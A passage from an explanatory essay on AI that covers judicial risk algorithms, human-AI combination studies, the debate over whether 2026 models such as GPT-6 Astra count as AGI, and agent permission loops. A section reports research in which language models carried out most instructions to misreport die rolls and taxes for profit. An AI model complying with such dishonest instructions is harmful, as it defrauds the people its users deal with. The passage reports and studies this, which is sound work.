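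Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about a large city in the mid-Atlantic region, where the court assigned defendants to judges more or less at random. For each judge, they estimated how much misconduct there would have been if the algorithm had released the same share of defendants. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70 per cent of all judges would have done as well or better by overriding at random. On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points.

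The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Dane County's formula recommended cash bail in more than a third of cases, whereas the judge, when deciding without the formula's recommendation, required it in about a quarter. Ben-Michael and colleagues counted that severity against the formula. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate constant, so they tested only whether the judge or the algorithm ranked defendants better by risk. A formula can rank people well and still have a badly chosen cut-off, in which case changing the cut-off might help more than adding a reviewer. The courts also used different algorithms, and neither paper's results are final even for its own setting, since one used interim data and the other was a working paper without peer review.

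The remaining 10 per cent of judges in the mid-Atlantic city did better than the algorithm. They had similar experience to the others and overrode it about as often, but they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. In a survey, they put more weight on defendants' mental health, drug problems and finances, none of which the algorithm used. The weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. They also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after hearing the case of another defendant arrested for a serious violent offence while on release.

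If all judges may override an algorithm, their overrides will therefore reflect both useful knowledge and noise. A court could in principle give more discretion to judges whose overrides turn out well, but it would first have to measure the results of each judge's overrides.

### People and AI against the better of the two

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment had measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. Because the tasks ranged from medical diagnosis to spotting fake reviews, the paper compared results in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores spread around their average.

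| What they compared | Effect of combining | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Combination against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, for decisions | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, for creating content | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, where people were better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

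People did considerably better with AI than without it, but on average the two together did slightly worse than the better of them alone. The combination fell short on tasks where people chose among fixed options. It did better on tasks such as writing or making images, although that gain is based on only 34 results and could be due to chance.

Two tasks from one experiment illustrate why it matters whether people or the AI are better at a task to begin with. In detecting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time and people 55 per cent, and together they scored 69 per cent. In classifying pictures of birds, the AI scored 73 per cent and people 81 per cent, and together they reached 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at recognising when the AI is wrong. The override formula gives the four-point loss on hotel reviews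 if, for example, people overrode a fifth of the AI's answers and were right to do so two times in five.

Neither explaining the AI's answer nor displaying its confidence significantly changed the results, so adding an explanation to the screen may not improve human review. A person made the final decision in more than 95 per cent of the systems. Only three experiments divided the work in advance so that the person and the AI each did the parts they were better at. Those three showed a small average gain, but there is too little evidence to recommend the approach with confidence.

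The better of the two is also a demanding standard, because an experimenter can identify it after marking the answers, while a hospital has to choose beforehand and may choose wrongly. Results also varied widely between experiments, so the average of −0.23 is a poor guide to any particular workplace.

Most of these experiments came before people routinely asked language models for advice, but later trials in medicine show a similar difficulty. In October 2024 Ethan Goh and colleagues reported that 50 American doctors diagnosed written cases about equally well with and without GPT-4, a language model released in 2023. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors who worked without it. In a trial the same group published in 2025, 92 doctors had to decide how to manage patients, and access to GPT-4 raised their scores by about 6.5 points, roughly to the level of the model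 alone.

Patients may find the advice harder to use. Andrew Bean and colleagues reported in 2025 that three language models, given full descriptions of ten medical situations, named a relevant condition about 95 per cent of the time. But when about 1,300 members of the British public took the part of the patient, those who consulted the models named a relevant condition less than 35 per cent of the time, no better than those who used whatever sources they liked. Many users left out important details or failed to pick out the right suggestion from the model's reply.

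These trials used written cases and models that are now old. Better models would give better advice but also leave fewer errors for a reviewer to find. If the pattern Vaccaro and colleagues found holds, a doctor who improved on a mediocre system could lower the accuracy of an excellent one.

### Delegation and cheating

Reviewers can add moral restraint as well as correct predictions. An employee may refuse an instruction because it is dishonest, and an employer may hesitate to give one. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested how delegating a task to a machine affects this restraint.

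Participants saw ten die rolls in private and earned 1 to 6 cents for each, depending on the number they reported, so they could earn more by lying. In the first study, 597 people either reported the numbers themselves or instructed a machine to report them.

| How the numbers were reported | Participants who were honest |
|---|---|
| By the participant | About 95% |
| By a machine, following the participant's rule for each number | About 75% |
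| By a machine, trained on example data the participant chose | About 50% |
| By a machine, with a dial set between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

In a second study, 801 people could choose whether to delegate, and those who did showed much the same pattern. Köbis and colleagues had expected more cheating with the examples and the dial, because these let people profit from a lie without spelling it out. They had not expected more cheating among people who wrote explicit rules, which suggests that people find it easier to lie through a machine even when they dictate the lie.

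The dial may also have encouraged cheating by presenting profit as a legitimate goal. But changing its labels made little difference, and the main results held when the researchers analyzed the numbers people reported instead of classifying participants as honest or dishonest.

People cheated more through a machine than when they acted themselves, but only slightly more, if at all, than when they delegated to another person. When 390 participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, about a quarter asked for some cheating, with no clear difference between instructions for people and for language models. In a tax game, participants told machines to declare an average of 82.9 per cent of their income and told people to declare 85 per cent.

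The larger difference was that language models obeyed more often than people. Human agents carried out only about 25 to 40 per cent of instructions to cheat as much as possible, although they lost money by refusing. Four language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, carried out about 95 per cent in the die game and 60 per cent in the tax game. General reminders about fairness reduced the models' compliance somewhat. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls to the user's instructions worked best, but a company could not easily do this for every kind of fraud.

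The sums were tiny, and newer models may refuse more often. Still, a firm that replaces its clerks with software loses the ones who would have refused. The prediction studies cannot measure that loss, because they count a refusal as useful only if it makes an answer more accurate.

### The case against required oversight

Many governments let agencies use algorithms only if a person oversees them, and some require this oversight by law. Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). Some restricted fully automated decisions, some gave officials the power to override the algorithm, and some required human involvement to be "meaningful".

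Green argued that people generally cannot provide the oversight these policies require. If so, a rule requiring oversight has "the perverse effect of alleviating scrutiny", because it reassures the public while leaving the algorithm's faults in place. It can also shift blame from the people who bought the system to the official who signed off on the decision. The Dutch benefits officials had a role in the process, but nobody told them why the model had flagged a family.

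Green wanted an agency to show, before using an algorithm, that the algorithm suits the decision and that the proposed oversight works, with evidence the public can examine. The mixed results from the courts support this proposal, though they weaken any claim that human review always fails. Dane County's judge apparently improved on the formula and most of the mid-Atlantic judges did not, but merely requiring a judge's review would not have shown which judges did. An agency could test its reviewers by withholding recommendations at random, as Dane County did, or by planting known errors among the cases they see.

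Defenders of human review can reply that average accuracy is the wrong test, because a reviewer may be there to catch rare disasters. Suppose officials override 100 recommendations out of 10,000, and only 20 of the overrides are right. Accuracy falls by 0.6 percentage points. But if each correction prevents ten times as much harm as each needless override causes, review prevents more harm than it causes when more than about 9 per cent of overrides are right. For example, a doctor who noticed that MYCIN's cholera patient was dying of dehydration would justify many unnecessary checks.

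The weakness in this reply is that Skitka's students were worst at catching rare failures. An official who has seen 500 correct recommendations in a row is poorly prepared to catch an error in the next one. The reply is stronger when something directs attention to the unusual case, such as a warning that the software has processed few similar ones.

Another defence of human review is based on dignity. The legal scholars Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argued in 2019 that whoever judges a person should be someone who could one day stand in that person's place. A machine can't be arrested or refused a loan, so on this view even a perfectly accurate automated judge would fall short. Experiments on accuracy can't refute this argument, because it is about what people owe one another. But it doesn't support every arrangement that includes a person. An officer who could stand in the applicant's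 place still hasn't considered her case if he approves sixty refusals in an afternoon without opening the files.

Green's argument applies less to appeals than to other parts of human review. A routine reviewer mostly sees the data the machine has already used, whereas a person who appeals can bring new information, such as a payslip or the reason for a missed payment. People with a good case also have more reason to appeal, so a larger share of overrides should be right on appeal than in routine review. But an appeal may help only the person who brings it, as happened when Australian tribunals cancelled individual Robodebt demands.

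## 2018 to 2026: models that do many tasks, and the dispute over calling them general

The formula in Dane County's courts could only score defendants. GPT-4, which the American doctors consulted, could also have translated their notes or found a bug in the clinic's website, although nobody had built it for medicine, translation or programming. It belongs to a line of models that OpenAI began in 2018. By September 2026, the president of OpenAI and the chief executive of Nvidia, which makes the chips these models run on, were saying that AGI had arrived.

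### How a narrow training task produces a broad model

A language model starts with a single task, which is to predict the next word of a text. (Strictly, it predicts the next token, which may be only part of a word.) It assigns a probability to every possible continuation, and the training software then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the word that actually came next more likely. The size of the error is:

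error = −ln(probability the model gave to the right word)

If the model gave the right word a 5 per cent chance, the error is 3.0, compared with 0.5 if it gave the word a 60 per cent chance. Training repeats this over billions or trillions of words.

The models can do many tasks because the texts they learn to continue involve many tasks. Continuing "17 + 25 =" takes arithmetic, continuing a half-written program takes some knowledge of programming, and finishing a French sentence printed below its English original takes translation. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has given the example of a detective novel that breaks off just before the detective names the murderer. A model that predicts the name reliably must have picked up something about the plot.

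AlphaGo's training could not broaden it in this way. DeepMind first trained it to imitate expert players' moves and then had it play against itself. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. But the program received only board positions and produced only moves, so no one could even ask it another question. Its successor AlphaZero used one fairly general learning method for Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi, but DeepMind trained a separate copy for each game, so each copy was still narrow.

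Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks predicting text is special among training tasks. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, reports his suggestion that language is "AGI-complete", meaning that a machine that masters language gains much wider abilities. In people, though, brain damage can destroy speech and leave the ability to play chess or do mathematics intact. Agüera y Arcas replies that language and reasoning do not separate as cleanly in a language model.

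### Putting the task in the prompt

OpenAI's first GPT model, in 2018, still needed further training for each task. With GPT-2, in 2019, researchers found that they could sometimes just describe the task in the prompt, the text a user gives the model. If they put "TL;DR:" after a news article, GPT-2 tended to write a summary, because people online use those letters to introduce one. The summaries were poor, and on the standard measure they barely beat three sentences picked at random from the article.

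GPT-3, a much larger model released in 2020, did better, especially when the prompt included a few examples. A prompt might list four English words with their French translations, then a fifth English word without one, and the most likely continuation is the missing translation. After seeing some worked sums, GPT-3 could also add two-digit numbers almost perfectly, but it got only about 9 per cent of five-digit sums right. The examples in the prompt do not change the model's parameters, so nothing it picks up from them carries over to the next conversation.

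A model trained only to predict text is awkward to use because it may respond to a question with three more questions, as though continuing an exam paper. In 2022 OpenAI reported a way to fix this. People wrote good answers to sample instructions for the model to imitate, then ranked several of the model's own answers from best to worst. The researchers trained a second model to predict those rankings and used its scores as the reward in reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely. People preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many parameters.

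From 2024, developers also used reinforcement learning heavily on problems whose answers software can check, such as mathematics and programming. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that this training alone had raised one model's score on a difficult American mathematics contest from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent. The model had learned to write out long chains of reasoning before answering. This training works best where checking is easy, which is one plausible reason models improved faster at competition mathematics than at jobs where nobody can quickly mark the result.

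### Measuring generality with a formula

A model that attempts every task is not necessarily good at many of them. Researchers have proposed several ways of measuring breadth, and the most abstract is a formula that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter published in 2007. They had collected about 70 definitions of intelligence and boiled them down to an ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments:

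Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all μ in E

The symbols mean:

- π is the agent whose intelligence is being measured.
- μ is one environment, such as a game or a maze, that gives the agent observations and rewards.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate, with rewards scaled so that the total never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to earn in that environment.
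- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, defined as the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it.
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's score.

The factor 2^(−K(μ)) halves an environment's weight for each extra bit of complexity. With only three environments and some invented agents, the calculation looks like this:

| | Environment of 3 bits | Environment of 5 bits | Environment of 10 bits | Score |
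|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.125 | 0.031 | 0.001 | |
| Specialist's reward | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.001 |
| All-rounder's reward | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.079 |
| Beginner's reward | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.125 |

The all-rounder scores far higher than a specialist that is perfect in one complicated environment, as it should on a measure of generality. But the beginner, which can do only the simplest task, scores higher than both. Mastering Go would add almost nothing to AlphaGo's score, because Go takes far more than ten bits to describe.

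No program can compute K for every environment, so nobody can calculate a real system's score exactly. K also depends on the programming language used to measure length, and in 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter showed that an unlucky choice of language can give a capable agent a low score. The formula is still useful as a definition because it shows that defining generality requires a set of tasks and a weight for each. José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe designed a test based on similar ideas that generates interactive environments and adjusts to the speed and level of the agent taking it.

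### Chollet's learning efficiency

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, objected in 2019 to measuring intelligence by skill, because a developer can buy skill at any one task with enough data or built-in knowledge. He defined intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency" over a range of tasks, in the wording that ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI* reproduces. Leaving out the technical details, his formula has this shape:

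intelligence ≈ average of (skill gained × difficulty of generalising) ÷ (priors + experience)

Priors are what the system starts with, and experience is what it sees while learning. Generalising is difficult when the final test differs a lot from the practice. If two programs reach the same standard at a new card game, one after 20 games and the other after 20 million, they are equally skilled, but Chollet would call the first far more intelligent. AlphaGo Zero, a version of AlphaGo that learned without human games, played itself about 4.9 million times in three days, more games than anyone could play in a lifetime.

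Chollet's measure is fairer than a skills test to someone who has never seen the task. But it is hard to apply to a language model, because nobody outside the company that trained it knows which parts of its training resemble the test. The measure may also matter little to a bank choosing software. If a model reads contracts well, the bank may not care how much text it needed to learn how, since the developer mainly pays for that training.

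### A grid and a profile

Morris and colleagues, whose separation of performance from generality came up earlier, arranged the two in a grid. Apart from a bottom level for software with no AI in it, the 2023 version ran:

| Performance | Compared with people | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | As good as an unskilled person, or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
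| Competent | At least the median skilled adult | Siri | None |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, a grammar checker | None |
| Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None |

To reach a level in the general column, a system must perform at that level on most of a wide range of cognitive tasks. Morris and colleagues did not settle on a list of tasks, and a model's level depends on which ones are included. Today's models would rate higher on a list made up mostly of programming and exam questions than on one made up mostly of jobs that take weeks.

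*A Definition of AGI*, published by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues in October 2025, defined AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divided that standard into ten abilities worth 10 points each, using the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of human test results.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
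| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total out of 100 | 27 | 57 |

Developers have since replaced these models, so 57 per cent does not measure how close AI is to AGI today. The rows are more informative than the totals. GPT-5 had full marks in mathematics and none for storing new memories, which would be extraordinary in a person. Hendrycks and colleagues warned that a total can hide such a gap, since a system could score 90 and still have a kind of amnesia. Weighting the abilities equally is also a choice. Psychologists grouped these abilities by studying how people's scores vary together, and machines need not have the same combinations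 of weaknesses.

### September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. At a briefing for journalists, its president, Greg Brockman, said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). He added that people might later date the creation of AGI to about this time and perhaps to this model. Three days later Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, posted that "AGI has arrived". Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* points out that OpenAI's launch materials did not formally make the claim.

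The best evidence on Brockman's side was ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games built on Chollet's idea of intelligence. The games come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules by trying things, guess the aim and then reach it. Chollet said in Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* that people can solve all the games, but that even the best AI models scored below 1 per cent when ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, introduced it in spring 2026.

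By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8 per cent, and the company partly blamed the test. Models take it through a harness, software that shows them the game and sends back their moves. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) objected that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move. Sol could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the model summarise old material, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent.

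ARC Prize then tested Astra both ways, as described in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes, while the "Provider Adapter" preserves its hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations, much as OpenAI had wanted.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
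| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The scores depend on how many actions the model took compared with people, as well as on the games it won. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48 per cent on the public games, so 62.7 per cent is not obviously below the human level. But OpenAI has an interest in the answer, and Astra's scores are from a different, semi-private set of games.

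A buyer can use the standard score to compare Astra with other companies' models under identical conditions. The adapter score better shows how well Astra learns a game when it can use the memory features OpenAI built for it. Those features made more difference than reasoning effort did. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra with the adapter and no reasoning beat Astra with the standard harness and maximum reasoning by 34 points. It also corrects a comparison, printed by The Next Web and many other outlets, between Astra's 99.9 per cent with the adapter and Sol's 7.8 per cent on the standard harness. On the standard harness, the score rose from Sol's 7.8 per cent to Astra's 62.7 per cent, which is still a very large improvement for two months.

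Chollet defends the stricter conditions by arguing that ordinary people solve the games without instructions or tools, so a true AGI should not need "special handholding", in the words of The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. This is a good argument against a harness that contains hints about the games, but a weaker one against a harness that provides memory, because people playing the games remember what they were thinking a move ago. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports a complaint that Astra's record scores rely on heavy "prompt optimization", but ARC Prize's description of the adapter mentions only preserved reasoning and condensed conversations.

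With the adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected machines to still need more exploration than people even after they could solve the games. Astra also invented a compact notation to keep track of each game, writing plans such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" to record which mechanisms to move and in what order.

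ARC Prize nonetheless declined to call Astra AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can, and it had said in advance that a near-perfect score would not prove that a system had this ability. The games are small, with fixed rules and definite goals. People also learn to handle situations with none of these features, such as a landlord's dispute with a tenant.

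Neither Brockman nor Huang had said which definition he was using. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compared Astra's results with the many tests researchers have proposed since Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. These tests include making coffee in a stranger's kitchen, earning a university degree and holding down ordinary jobs. The Society found no generally accepted test for AGI, and some of the proposed tests had never been tried on Astra.

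The Society also warned against adding up the achievements of different systems. OpenAI had just announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model had produced the proof, and Astra had only helped to check it. Generality is a property of a single system, so a company that owns a chess program, a translation program and a theorem prover still has only narrow systems.

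Gary Marcus, an AI researcher who often criticizes such claims, accused Huang of "an effort at a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". He and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, had earlier listed ten tasks and agreed that completing eight would be strong evidence of generality. Marcus thought Astra had completed one or two, according to Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026). By agreeing on the list in advance, they at least committed themselves to a standard. But the tasks include writing Pulitzer-worthy books and making Nobel-worthy discoveries, which hardly anyone could do, so a system could fail the test and still be as general as most people.

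Astra soon lost its lead. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 59 to Astra's 57 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which averages several tests. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 then reached 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. These scores do not show how well Gemini or Claude would learn unfamiliar games.

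### The case that current models are already general

Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that AGI already existed, because language models could do things their developers had not trained them to do. On this view, people confuse generality with skill. The first large language models were general even though they were not very good at anything, whereas a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that many people now use "AGI" to mean superintelligence or to ask whether a machine is conscious.

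The history of the term "AGI" supports this position. The term arose from a contrast with programs like Deep Blue, and a system that drafts contracts, explains jokes and repairs software is plainly not in that category. People also count as generally intelligent without being infallible or knowing every field.

This sets a low bar, because if attempting any task is enough, GPT-2 qualifies even though its summaries were hardly better than chance. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales has a higher standard in mind, and is confident that people will find "trivial things that an eight-year-old can do that Astra fails at". He and Agüera y Arcas could agree on every fact about Astra and still disagree about whether it is AGI, because they use different standards.

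### The case that something is missing

Some critics think current models lack reliability. OSWorld 2.0 tests whether a model can operate a computer, and AutomationBench whether it can carry through a business process with several stages. Astra scored 72.6 per cent on the first and 41.4 per cent on the second. Small error rates also accumulate over a long job. If a model gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, and one mistake ruins the result, it will complete a 100-step job this often:

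0.99^100 ≈ 37 per cent

The calculation underestimates how well models perform when they notice and correct their own mistakes. It also assumes that errors occur at random, whereas a model may fail at the same difficult step every time. But it explains how a system can seem expert in a short conversation and still be a poor replacement for an expert.

Gemini 4 Carbon had the best result of any model on a test of factual recall that penalises invented answers, but it scored only 54 on a scale from −100 to +100. If each right answer adds a point and each wrong one removes a point, a model that answered every question would score 54 by getting 77 per cent right. The questions are hard, and most people would do worse, but a person who doesn't know an obscure fact will say so more often than a model will.

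Other critics emphasise memory and continual learning, which means getting better at a job by doing it. A new employee who spends a year in an office learns which customers pay late and whose advice to ignore, but a language model normally begins each conversation with the parameters it had when training ended. Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the Astra launch, observes that the notations Astra invented for the games were useful only once, because it could not build on them in later tasks.

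Developers can work around this by letting a model save notes and search them later. That helps with facts, such as which customer pays late. It may help less with skills, since reading good notes about negotiating is not the same as having negotiated for a year. It is still unclear whether better notes will close the gap. A change in how Astra kept its own thoughts was enough to raise its ARC-AGI-3 score by 37 points, which is some reason not to rule this out.

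Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness makes a complaint closer to Chollet's. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the whole internet, and would learn and reason better than people after reading much less. Defenders of current models can reply that the human brain is also the product of hundreds of millions of years of evolution. Chollet's formula includes that inheritance as priors, but nobody knows how to compare it with a trillion words of text.

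### The case that generality comes in degrees

Ethan Mollick, who studies the use of AI at the University of Pennsylvania, tested Claude Fable 5.2 before its release and asked whether it was as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do on a computer. His answer in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* is "almost". From a single request, the model worked out how to control a small USB keyboard that had no public instructions and wrote six games for it. In another test, it considered 22 business ideas and developed one that used public records from 201 local governments to tell equipment sales staff about planned park and water projects. He still found important areas where it was well behind people, and he calls this uneven mixture "jagged AGI".

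If ability is this uneven, AI may gradually do more tasks well without ever becoming general at a particular moment. The grid and the ten-part profile both fit this view. It also makes better sense of the arguments about Astra than a yes-or-no question does, because a hospital considering a model needs to know how well it does the hospital's own work, and can't learn that from whether the model is called general.

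A scale still has to combine the tasks, and the comparison of the all-rounder and the beginner showed that the result depends heavily on how they are weighted. Some uses also need a threshold, such as a contract that changes when AGI arrives or a law that applies only to general-purpose models, because these cannot partly take effect.

### LeCun's objection to the whole idea

Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, rejects the term AGI because he thinks human intelligence is not general either. People are good at the tasks their bodies and surroundings demanded, and they overlook the rest because they can't imagine it. In an online argument in December 2025 he used the optic nerve as an illustration. It has about a million fibres. If each is simply on or off, there are 2^1,000,000 possible signals, and any yes-or-no visual task is a rule that gives an answer for each signal. The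 number of such rules is:

2^(2^1,000,000)

Even five fibres would allow 32 signals and more than four billion rules. A brain has a limited number of connections, so it can learn only a vanishingly small share of the rules for a million fibres.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, answered that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that no finite system can be best at everything, but argued that a brain with enough time and memory could in principle learn anything a computer can compute, and that people who evolved to hunt and gather went on to invent chess and aircraft. Hassabis's argument is stronger if "general" has its ordinary meaning, because almost all the rules in LeCun's count are meaningless jumbles that nobody would want to learn. LeCun's argument does expose an assumption in tests that use people as the standard, since a machine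 could be broad in ways those tests don't measure.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. The announcement did not establish that the proof was correct. Elon Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived, without naming a model or giving evidence, as El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) notes. LeCun replied on 22 November with a more practical objection, that there was still no car that could drive itself in all conditions, a task most 17-year-olds learn with about 20 hours of practice.

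Readers quoted in NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) objected that a 17-year-old has also had 17 years of training, and that driverless cars already carry paying passengers. Both points are fair, but the contrast between a machine that helps with a 160-year-old mathematics problem and a robot that struggles with chores an eight-year-old can do still supports LeCun's view that intelligence comes in specialised forms, even if one of those forms is now very broad.

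### What companies gain from the label

In his post, Huang credited Nvidia's hardware and said that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Grace Blackwell systems, according to Free Press Journal's *'AGI Has Arrived'*. Customers who believe those machines produced AGI have a reason to buy more of them. Astra cannot have convinced Huang that AGI was here, because Semafor had reported months earlier that he already thought so. At that time, the best models scored below 1 per cent on ARC-AGI-3.

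Declaring AGI could once have been worth billions to OpenAI, because its earlier agreements with Microsoft limited Microsoft's rights to any technology that counted as AGI. The Information, a technology news site, reported in 2024 that the companies had privately defined AGI as a system able to earn about $100 billion in profits. Huxiu reports that a fixed term has since replaced the AGI trigger in the contract. When a journalist asked Brockman whether he was formally declaring AGI, he said AGI was no longer tied to the Microsoft agreement and was now more of a mission or a spiritual concept. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called it an "irrelevant marketing term".

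These interests don't make the claims false, and critics of AI also attract attention by rejecting them. But companies are more careful when they write to investors, because misleading them can lead to lawsuits. For *Big companies are starting to mention smarter-than-human AI in their filings*, Caporal (2026) searched filings with the US securities regulator from January 2023 to mid-October 2026 for "AGI", "superintelligence" and similar terms. He found that 29 companies had used these terms about their own business, 14 to describe an opportunity and 6 to describe a risk. Of 515 large American companies, 437 mentioned AI in their 2026 annual reports, but only Meta mentioned AGI or superintelligence.

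## 2023 to 2026: from assistants that answer to agents that act

Whether or not a language model counts as AGI, its output is mostly text, so it can't buy a stove or delete a file until someone connects it to software that can. Developers began doing this widely in 2023. That March, OpenAI let ChatGPT use plug-ins from companies such as Expedia, and the game developer Toran Bruce Richards released Auto-GPT, a program that called GPT-4 repeatedly to pursue a goal and often got stuck in loops. By 2025, OpenAI's Operator could click through websites, and Anthropic's Claude Code could edit and run programs on people's own computers.

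Early agents did poorly on GAIA, a set of tasks that people find simple but that take several steps and tools. In 2023, people scored 92 per cent and GPT-4 with plug-ins scored 15 per cent. The leading systems have since reached the mid-to-high 80s, according to *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026) by the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), through which four British regulators coordinate their work. The forum warns that some of this gain may come from developers tuning their systems to the test.

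Companies still mean different things by "agent". Lassiter and Bent quote OpenAI's definition, which emphasises doing tasks independently for the user, and Anthropic's, which emphasises the model directing its own process and tool use. A program that files expense claims by following a fixed script could be an agent under OpenAI's definition but not Anthropic's.

### The agent loop

Suppose a camper asks a shopping agent to buy a stove for less than £60. Most agents would handle the request with a loop like this:

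1. The surrounding software sends the model the request and a list of tools, such as "search" and "pay", with a note of the information each one needs.
2. The model produces either an ordinary reply or a tool call, a line of text that names a tool and fills in the details, such as `search(item="camping stove", max_price=60)`.
3. The software compares the call with its permission rules. It may let the call through, refuse it, or stop and ask the user.
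4. If the call goes through, the software runs the tool and gets a result, here a list of stoves.
5. The software adds the result to what the model has already received and sends it all back. The model then produces its next output, as in step 2.
6. The loop ends when the model gives an ordinary reply, the user stops it, or it reaches a limit on time or money.

After a few rounds the model produces `pay(item="two-burner stove", price=48)`. If the rules require the camper's approval, this line is a recommendation, and nothing is bought until she presses a button. If the rules allow any payment under £60 without her approval, the same output from the same model is an action, and the stove is ordered.

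The bank's software made one decision per applicant, but an agent may make dozens in a single task, and different rules can apply to different kinds of decision. Many people would let a shopping agent search freely but have it ask before paying. Users don't always know which rules apply. Lassiter and Bent cite a 2026 study by Shome and colleagues in which people hesitated to give an agent instructions because they couldn't tell how much it might do in response.

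### Errors over many steps

When an adviser makes a mistake, a person has a chance to notice it before anything happens. When an agent makes a mistake at step three, it may build on that mistake at step four. At 99 per cent reliability per step, a model that had a 37 per cent chance of finishing a 100-step job has a 61 per cent chance of finishing 50 steps (0.99^50), again assuming that errors are independent and that any one of them ruins the result. Small differences in reliability matter a great deal over a long job:

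| Reliability of each step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 8% | Under 0.01% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 82% |

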